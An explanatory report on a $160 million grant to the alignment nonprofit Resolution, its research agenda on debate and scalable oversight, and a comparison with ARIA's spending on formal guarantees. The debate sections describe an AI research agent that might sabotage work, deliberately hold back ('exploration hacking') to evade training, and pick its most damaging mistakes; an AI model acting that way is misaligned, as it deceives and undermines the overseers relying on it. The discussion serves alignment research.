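In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit seeking stronger grounds for trusting superintelligent AI than testing can provide. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The grant is almost 20 times the $8.2 million in earlier grants for formal guarantees, but only part of Resolution's work concerns such guarantees.

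### Terms and reasons

Resolution will receive a base of $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The money will pay for researchers, AI models that help with the reasoning, and chips for small and medium-sized experiments. Coefficient is the only funder for now. The first conversation took place six weeks before Coefficient confirmed the grant, so probably by late May, before Resolution had launched.

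*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that Coefficient Giving wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and gives Resolution as the example. Coefficient's other reasons apply to all its work on AI. It thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and it expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so those that grow now will be better able to use the new donors' money. Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025 and was on course for over $1 billion in 2026. Resolution's grant would be up to 16% of the 2026 total.

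None of these reasons explains why Coefficient chose theory. In early 2025 it preferred experiments to mathematics and expected to make grants of no more than $5 million. But its research areas that year already included singular learning theory and estimates of rare misbehaviour, both of which are on Resolution's agenda, so a bigger budget and confidence in the founders may explain the grant better than a change of mind about theory.

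### The founders and the Alignment Project

Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent. Two weeks later it changed its name because a formal verification start-up was already using "Sequent". Irving said the new name refers partly to resolution in logic, a standard method of generating proofs.

Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the institute's alignment team. The other founders came from Timaeus, the nonprofit with an ARIA seed grant. One of them, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in mathematics to apply singular learning theory to AI safety.

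The institute's alignment team ran The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for alignment research around the world. Its backers include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, including ARIA, philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI announced a contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The contribution gave OpenAI no influence over the choice of projects. Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, in subjects from complexity theory to cognitive science. Shafi Goldwasser, a computer scientist who advises the fund, considers approaches that seek provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental" because AI systems are attractive targets for attack.

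The fund attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Irving wrote that about 100 were very promising, but that the fund was £13–17 million short of what it needed to support them. A contribution the size of OpenAI's would cover between a third and 43% of that gap. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of the grant to Resolution.

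In Smith's (2026) interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Berger argued that philanthropy should build AI safety expertise because governments move more slowly and their AI institutes have struggled to keep staff. Resolution's founding team is an example of staff leaving such an institute, but Irving told 80,000 Hours that he left for family reasons. He also said that the institute found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones.

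### Resolution's agenda

AI companies mostly learn about alignment by experimenting on models that people can still supervise. Irving doubts that the results will carry over to superintelligent systems. He gives an example from his time at Google DeepMind, where his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist. When the team later trained it to write poetry as well, its answers stayed acceptable, but it would write extremely racist poems. Somebody noticed the problem and could fix it, whereas a superintelligent system might do irreversible harm before anyone noticed.

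Resolution therefore wants principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training will continue elsewhere. It does not know which line of research will provide them, so it plans to pursue several at once, each under a director with considerable independence:

- Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided.
- Learning theory, including singular learning theory.
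- Heuristic arguments, which estimate what a network will do from its internal structure.
- Game theory and the theory of agents.
- Personas, which are clusters of traits that a model tends to show together. For instance, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it also began to praise dictators.

Resolution expects work in each of these areas to help the others. For example, learning theory might identify the stage of training at which a model's character is easiest to change, and scalable oversight could identify what the change should be. The organisation aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and plans to publish the obstacles it finds as well as its successes.

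It also intends to automate much of the research. Irving thinks theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because a proof is either valid or not, which gives an AI model a clear target. He says AI companies do hardly any theory, so even modest progress would add something new.

### How debate is supposed to keep AI honest

Among other things, Resolution hopes to prove an "asymptotic guarantee", a theorem that a training method will make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare if certain quantities, such as the amount of training, are large enough. The best-developed example is debate, which Irving and others proposed in 2018.

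Two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for a human judge. Suppose one of them supports its answer with ten subclaims, each of those with ten more, and so on for six levels. The argument then rests on a million small claims, too many to check. But the opponent only has to choose the weakest subclaim at each level, so the debate follows a single path and the judge checks one small claim at the end. If the answer is wrong and the opponent can always find the faulty subclaim, the system defending the answer loses. In theory, ideal debaters could settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

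Real debaters cannot always find the fault in an argument. For example, a dishonest debater could claim that 8,051, which is 83 × 97, is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Anyone can refute this by finding the range that contains 83. With a 600-digit number, a quick test can show that it is not prime, but both debaters may be unable to say which range contains a factor. The dishonest debater then wins by asking the opponent to point out the mistake. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes discovered the problem at OpenAI when human debaters argued over physics questions in front of a judge who did not know the answers.

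*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules. One system, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims, but the other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. It could answer 90% for each of the ten ranges. The prover can't tell which range is wrong either, so it can't show that any one estimate is wrong, and it no longer wins the debate by hiding the fault.

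### What the theorem assumes

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Irving and a fourth author worked out what else a developer would need before relying on such a theorem. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four steps.

| Claim | Support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to debate almost as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement | Evidence that the agent is not holding back |
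| An agent that debates this well is rarely wrong | A theorem about the rules of debate | Reliable human judges and "stable" questions |
| The agent stays accurate in use | Training continues during use | Protection where even one error is dangerous |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | The agent works in an isolated data centre, which operators regularly reset | An argument for less restricted settings |

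Only the second claim rests mainly on mathematics. Under the theorem, the answers at equilibrium, where neither debater gains by changing its strategy, will be close to those of a procedure too large to carry out, in which human judges examine every branch of the argument. If the judges share a bias, that procedure gives wrong answers, and so does debate.

The answer must also be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change it. Suppose a conclusion needs 1,000 independent subclaims to be true. If each has a 99.99% chance of being true, the conclusion has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99.9% chance, the conclusion has only about a 37% chance. A tiny error in each estimate can therefore make a likely conclusion look unlikely. Such errors would hardly affect a conclusion that needs only most of the subclaims to be true. For unstable questions the prover-estimator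 rules give no answer, which is safe but unhelpful if most research questions are unstable.

The first claim is the weakest, because an agent might deliberately avoid an argument it does not want people to learn about. Training can only reward arguments the agent tries, so the agent's performance would level off and look as if training had reached an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues have ideas for detecting this "exploration hacking", but know of no robust method.

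"Large enough" may also mean impractically large. If the error rate is a constant divided by √n, where n is the number of training debates, a method with a constant of 1 reaches 1% error after 10,000 debates. A method with a constant of 1,000 has the same asymptotic guarantee but needs 10 billion debates.

Finally, an error rate doesn't show which answers are wrong. An agent that takes 10,000 actions with a 1% error rate can make 100 mistakes, and a hostile agent would choose the most damaging ones. Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every mistake is as harmful as possible. Even then, 100 mistakes are tolerable if a disaster would require 200 coordinated bad actions before the next reset, but the guarantee is of little use if a single bad action would be enough.

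Two recent papers address different parts of this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents simpler rules for the same stable questions, with guarantees that hold in the worst case, not just on average. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory should centre on learning. This seems right, because a proof that honest play is the best strategy does not show that training will find it.

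Resolution says it is "not aiming to prove such guarantees for neural networks". It plans to make assumptions about training, prove guarantees from them, and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. Even then, the theorems may not strictly apply. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that any of the methods in use will work at scale.

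### Compared with ARIA's proofs about outputs

ARIA's cybersecurity projects prove properties of finished products, so the proofs hold regardless of how the AI model that wrote the products was trained or whether it is hostile. Debate does not certify any single answer, and its guarantee fails if the model successfully held back during training.

Debate has the advantage of not requiring a formal specification. A company might ask an AI agent whether an experiment shows that another model is honest. No proof assistant can answer that, but a human judge helped by two debaters might. So Resolution could help with the tasks that critics of guaranteed-safe AI consider hardest to specify, though with much weaker assurance. Both approaches still depend on people, either to write the right specification or to judge the final claims correctly.

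### Doubts about automated research

Some of the strongest doubts about automating alignment research come from Resolution's founders. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which Irving and Pfau co-wrote, argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if they are not trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people's judgement of it is unreliable. Training agents to please human reviewers removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others.

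Combining results is also difficult. Suppose three studies each have a 10% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If the same AI model ran all three and made the same error in each, the chance could be as high as 10%. Researchers in other fields often discover such errors through later failures, but a failure by a superintelligent system could be catastrophic.

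*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful about experimental alignment work, which resembles normal science, than about other kinds, which it warns may be unusually hard to evaluate. The results so far fit this distinction. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents reduced ten measurable failures, and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. It cautions that these results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

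Resolution acknowledges these doubts and is not confident that automation will work in time. It plans to check ideas with both proofs and experiments, so that a mistake would have to pass two different tests to go unnoticed. This should help, although neither test can settle whether a theorem's definition of honesty matches what people mean by the word. Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and plans to rely on experienced researchers for it, so automation would speed up the work that is already easiest to check.

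### Doubts about concentrating the money

*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. The essay is about the funder, not about Resolution, but Resolution is a clear example because it has no other donor if Coefficient withholds the $52 million. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources later.

The grant also concentrates researchers in one organisation. Resolution concedes that it may compete with smaller groups for the few researchers experienced enough to found an organisation, and does not plan to train people early in their careers. But it argues that researchers exchange ideas faster within one organisation. If separate groups share results every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get only six exchanges. A large organisation can also afford the security that AI companies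 may require before they share their best models. To limit the harm to others, Resolution plans to publish openly by default, advocate for smaller groups with funders, and pass on a small part of its base grant.

The case for close cooperation is reasonable, but it does not show that one organisation needed this much money at the start. The shortfall Irving reported for the Alignment Project was at most about $23 million, a seventh of the grant. Covering it would have supported dozens of projects that reviewers had already judged promising. Resolution could make up for some of this by regranting, but it would then choose which of its alternatives to fund.

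Resolution decided against joining an AI company partly because "we might need to yell" if alignment proves too hard. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, welcomed this independence, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies Resolution might criticise. Resolution is not fully independent, since it needs the companies' models for its research. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of their future giving, so some of Resolution's later funding could come from these executives, who have a stake in its findings.

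## Comparing ARIA's spending with philanthropic spending

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI. Coefficient Giving has now committed more than ARIA if that grant counts as money for formal guarantees, and far less if it doesn't. The table converts pounds at $1.33, almost the same rate OpenAI used for its gift to the Alignment Project, which makes ARIA's £59 million about $78 million. The choice of rate hardly matters, since ARIA's budget would be $77 million at $1.30.

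| Money | Kind of figure | Amount | ARIA's budget divided by this amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | Budget, 2024 to 2027 | $78m (£59m) | 1 |
| ARIA: Safeguarded AI | Awards signed by March 2026 | at least $35m (£26m) | |
| ARIA: programme and seed grants | Spending, April 2024 to March 2026 | $22m (£16.9m) | |
| Open Philanthropy: Stanford (Barrett) and Atlas Computing | Grants | $0.25m | 309 |
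| The same, plus NSF | Grants | $5.25m | 15 |
| The same, plus NSF and Resolution | Grants, including $52m that is conditional | $165m | 0.5 |
| Future of Life Institute | Grants for chip governors, 2024 | $1.0m | 78 |
| Beneficial AI Foundation | Spending, 2024 | $0.7m | 117 |
| Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | Grants closest to guarantees, 2023 to 2026 | $7.6m | 10 |
| LawZero's private donors | Gifts | over $35m | about 2 |
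| Mathematics donors | Published gifts, 2023 to 2026 | $44m | 1.8 |

### Three ways to count Open Philanthropy's grants

The narrowest count includes only Open Philanthropy's grants to Stanford for Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri ($153,820) and to Atlas Computing ($100,000). ARIA's budget is about 300 times the total of these grants.

Adding the $5 million for NSF reduces the ratio to about 15. This is a better measure, because the NSF grant was the only one before 2026 whose stated purpose was guarantees of safety. But it may still overstate Open Philanthropy's contribution, because the first round of awards suggests that only about $2.3 million of the grant reached projects seeking a mathematical guarantee. In that case, the ratio is about 31.

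Adding Resolution brings the total to about $165 million, twice ARIA's budget. Without the conditional $52 million, the total is still 1.4 times ARIA's budget. But Resolution does not aim to prove guarantees for neural networks, and much of its work concerns other kinds of theory. The total would equal ARIA's budget if about 46% of Resolution's grant counted as funding for formal guarantees. If only a third counted, ARIA's budget would be larger.

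The ratio of 300 depends heavily on which small grants one includes. Including the $1 million for Theorem's founders would by itself reduce it to 63, and the grants to Percy Liang and Daniel Kang would bring it down to 24. Open Philanthropy also gave the University of Utah $140,000 for Daniel Brown's research on verifying how far an AI system is aligned with human values. This grant is a borderline case, since researchers can verify alignment by testing as well as by proof, and including it would change the ratio from 24 to 23.

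Adding all these grants to the count that includes NSF brings Open Philanthropy's total before Resolution to about $8.3 million, and ARIA's budget is just over nine times that. With Resolution, the total is still about twice ARIA's budget. ARIA's budget can therefore fairly be described as roughly 10 to 15 times Open Philanthropy's before July 2026, while the "300 times" figure comes mostly from a very strict choice of which grants to count.

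The other donors' rows require similar care in reading, because most of that money was not earmarked for formal guarantees about AI. Tallinn's and Moskovitz's grants total nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's grants before Resolution, and the mathematics donors' gifts total more than half of ARIA's budget. The Future of Life Institute's two grants for verification projects would add to its $1 million.

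### What ARIA has spent

ARIA has spent much less than the £59 million it budgeted for Safeguarded AI. According to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), research spending on "Mathematics for Safe AI" was £2.3 million in the year to March 2025 and £14.6 million in the following year. These figures cover both Safeguarded AI and the seed grants, which are not part of the programme's budget. ARIA planned to spend no more than £5 million on seed grants, so the programme itself had cost between about £12 million and £17 million. That is 20% to 29% of its budget, with 21 months of the programme left.

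ARIA would have to spend at least £2.0 million a month to use the rest of the budget by December 2027, up from £1.2 million a month in 2025–26. The cybersecurity projects could account for much of the increase. But ARIA does not have to use the whole budget. Across all its programmes, it spent £152.3 million in 2025–26 out of the £183.9 million Parliament had authorised, and it says it does not try to spend up to the limit.

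ARIA's signed awards are the best match for Open Philanthropy's figures, which also count money awarded, whether or not it has been spent. ARIA's quarterly lists show that it had signed at least £26 million of programme awards by March 2026, at least four times as much as Open Philanthropy had awarded by then. Resolution's grant then took Coefficient's total to nearly five times ARIA's, though ARIA's cybersecurity awards since March will have narrowed the gap.

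More than half of the £26 million dates from July to September 2025. In those months ARIA signed five contracts, together worth £12.8 million, that appear to be for the platform. They went to the software companies Obsidian Systems and Ink & Switch, to HASH, and to Topos Institute and its UK subsidiary. The two Topos contracts total £2.6 million, which makes Topos considerably more dependent on ARIA than it appears from its accounts to September 2025.

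Even a signed contract can cost less than its stated value. Obsidian's is worth just under £4.0 million over 27 months, or about £148,000 a month if spread evenly. ARIA lists three payments to Obsidian for January to March 2026, averaging £65,000. The work may speed up, but if payments stayed at that monthly level, the contract would cost less than half its stated value.

Later accounts may list this spending under a different heading. By September 2026 ARIA had moved the programme to another of its research areas, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which also contains a separate programme on AI agents. An apparent fall in spending on mathematics for safe AI could therefore be only a change in how ARIA classifies it.

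### Software security and different periods

The cybersecurity call accounts for £20 million, about a third of ARIA's budget. For anyone who doesn't regard verified software as guaranteed-safe AI, the relevant figure is the remaining £39 million ($52 million). That is ten times Open Philanthropy's total including the NSF grant, and about a third of Coefficient's total including Resolution.

The same rule has to apply to both funders, but the narrow count includes ARIA's money for verified software and leaves out Open Philanthropy's grant to Theorem's founders, which paid for the same kind of work. ARIA's tooling money is harder to classify because engineers could use the same platform to verify a server or to model a power grid.

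The periods differ too. ARIA's budget covers about four years and averages $19.6 million a year. Open Philanthropy's $8.2 million in grants for formal guarantees, excluding Utah, goes back to 2017 and averages about $1 million a year over eight years. ARIA's budget is therefore about 19 times as large per year, but less than ten times as large in total. The annual comparison is more informative for the years when both were active. Resolution's grant has no announced end date, so its annual average can't be calculated reliably.

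### Money that appears twice

Several funds pool money from more than one donor. NSF's programme, for example, offered $20 million, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Adding the two figures would count Open Philanthropy's money twice.

The table leaves out the Alignment Project because the fund supports alignment research in general, and because a separate row would repeat money that some of its backers, including ARIA, already count. The UK AISI, which created the fund, says it started in July 2025 with over £15 million. Another £12 million had brought it to £27 million by the time of the first 60 awards.

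LawZero's row has the same problem because some of its private donors have their own rows. Some grantees, such as Atlas Computing, also fund others, and Resolution plans to. Adding up the table's rows therefore does not give a total for the field. The safest method is to count each gift once, either where it leaves the donor or where the researchers receive it.

Comparing ARIA with Coefficient also leaves out other governments and philanthropies. If Canada and Germany pay LawZero everything they have offered, and its probabilistic guarantees count as provable safety, governments will have put in more than Coefficient and Resolution combined. Including NSF's own $15 million would widen the gap slightly.

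### Size of awards

ARIA has spread its money over many small and medium-sized awards. The ten seed grants it signed between July and September 2025 ranged from £87,889 to £499,977 and averaged about £294,000. The largest programme contract in the same list is Obsidian's. Resolution's grant is worth about £120 million at $1.33 to the pound, about 30 times as much as Obsidian's contract.

Many small awards protect a funder if the projects can succeed or fail independently. ARIA's original plan offered less protection than the number of awards suggests, because the platform teams needed the theory teams' language and the application teams needed the platform. Coefficient put far more into one organisation, Resolution, but it intends to pursue several lines of research at once. If one fails, the others can continue, provided the organisation is well run.

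ARIA has also started small and added money later. After its supply-chain pilot, HASH won a platform contract worth £3.0 million. In January 2026 ARIA added £597,300 to an earlier grant to Topos's UK subsidiary, more than doubling it. This approach lets a funder learn how a team performs before committing larger sums, but it favours teams the funder already knows.

### Speed

Coefficient took six weeks from its first conversation with Resolution to confirming the grant. ARIA opened its platform call on 11 February 2025 and signed the contracts between mid-July and early September, five to seven months later. It planned to move faster in 2026, starting cybersecurity projects less than four months after opening the call for them.

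These figures are for different procedures, since Coefficient chose a single organisation by talking to its founders, while ARIA ran open competitions. Philanthropic funders are also slower when they run competitions. Coefficient announced its $40 million call five days before ARIA's platform call. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which some had to revise and resubmit. Coefficient kept the form open for them until 15 July, three months after the original deadline, and warned late applicants to expect slow replies because most of its staff had moved on to other stages. Funding through NSF took about eight months from the call to the first awards.

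Direct negotiation is quicker, but people the funder doesn't already know are less likely to be considered. Geoffrey Irving had run a well-known government research team before he approached Coefficient. A mathematician with a good idea but no such reputation would probably do better in an open call.

### Freedom to stop

ARIA can end any of its research agreements with 60 days' notice. The accounts describe this as part of its model, which lets programme directors cut projects and move the money elsewhere at short notice. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA would also decide after 12 months whether to continue each project under the platform contracts.

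This can save a lot of money on a risky project. Suppose a funder commits £14.2 million, the amount ARIA offered for the platform, and the recipients spend it evenly over 27 months. After 12 months they have spent about £6.3 million, and £7.9 million remains. If there is a 50% chance that the work deserves to continue, the expected cost is

£6.3m + 0.5 × £7.9m ≈ £10.3m.

A funder that could not stop would spend the full £14.2 million either way.

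Cancelling a project before the award costs even less. When ARIA cancelled the machine-learning competition, it had offered at most £1 million to teams preparing proposals, and it avoided committing £18 million.

Coefficient has a similar safeguard for the conditional third of Resolution's grant. Resolution's announcement mentions no right to withdraw the other $108 million. A commitment without that right is riskier for the funder but more useful to a new organisation, which has to persuade experienced researchers to leave secure jobs. They may be reluctant to leave for a contract that could end in two months.

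Open Philanthropy left such decisions about its $5 million to NSF.

### Public records

ARIA publishes far more about its finances than philanthropic funders do. Every quarter it lists each award and each payment over £25,000, and it presents audited accounts to Parliament. Outsiders can therefore see that Obsidian's work is costing less per month than its contract allows. But the lists omit project names, and ARIA withholds the names of people who receive awards as individuals, one of whom received a seed grant of £299,760.

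Open Philanthropy's announcements of the NSF and Stanford grants give the recipient, the amount and a short statement of purpose. They don't report how the recipients spent the money or what they found. For the NSF grant, project summaries are available from NSF, which is a government agency like ARIA. Resolution has disclosed more about the terms of its grant, including the conditional part.

The funders differ less in how they share research results. ARIA is paying for an open-source toolkit, and Resolution plans to publish openly by default. Open results matter most if a project fails, because other researchers can then avoid the same mistake. The public also loses less from a failure, since it may still get a usable proof library or a better understanding of an obstacle.

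### Who bears the loss

If Safeguarded AI fails, taxpayers lose the money, though even the full £59 million is less than £1 for each person in the UK. Parliament has accepted the risk, since the law that created ARIA lets it give special weight to research that could bring large benefits but is very likely to fail. ARIA still has to explain its spending to Parliament, and it can't spend the same money on its work on medicine or the climate.

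The direct cost to taxpayers would be much smaller if Resolution failed. Coefficient's donors had already decided to give their money away, so the main losers would be the other projects that could have used it. The public has no vote on which projects Coefficient funds, but it would share the consequences if Coefficient backed the wrong approach to controlling superintelligent AI.

Recipients also bear some of the risk. Except in rare cases, ARIA pays them only after they have shown what they spent, so a small company has to find the money for wages first. If work proceeds at an even rate, a 60-day notice period protects only about £300,000 of Obsidian's £4.0 million contract. Some applicants to the cancelled £18 million competition fared worse. ARIA had opened it to everyone, including teams it had not paid to prepare a proposal, and those teams had to cover their own costs.
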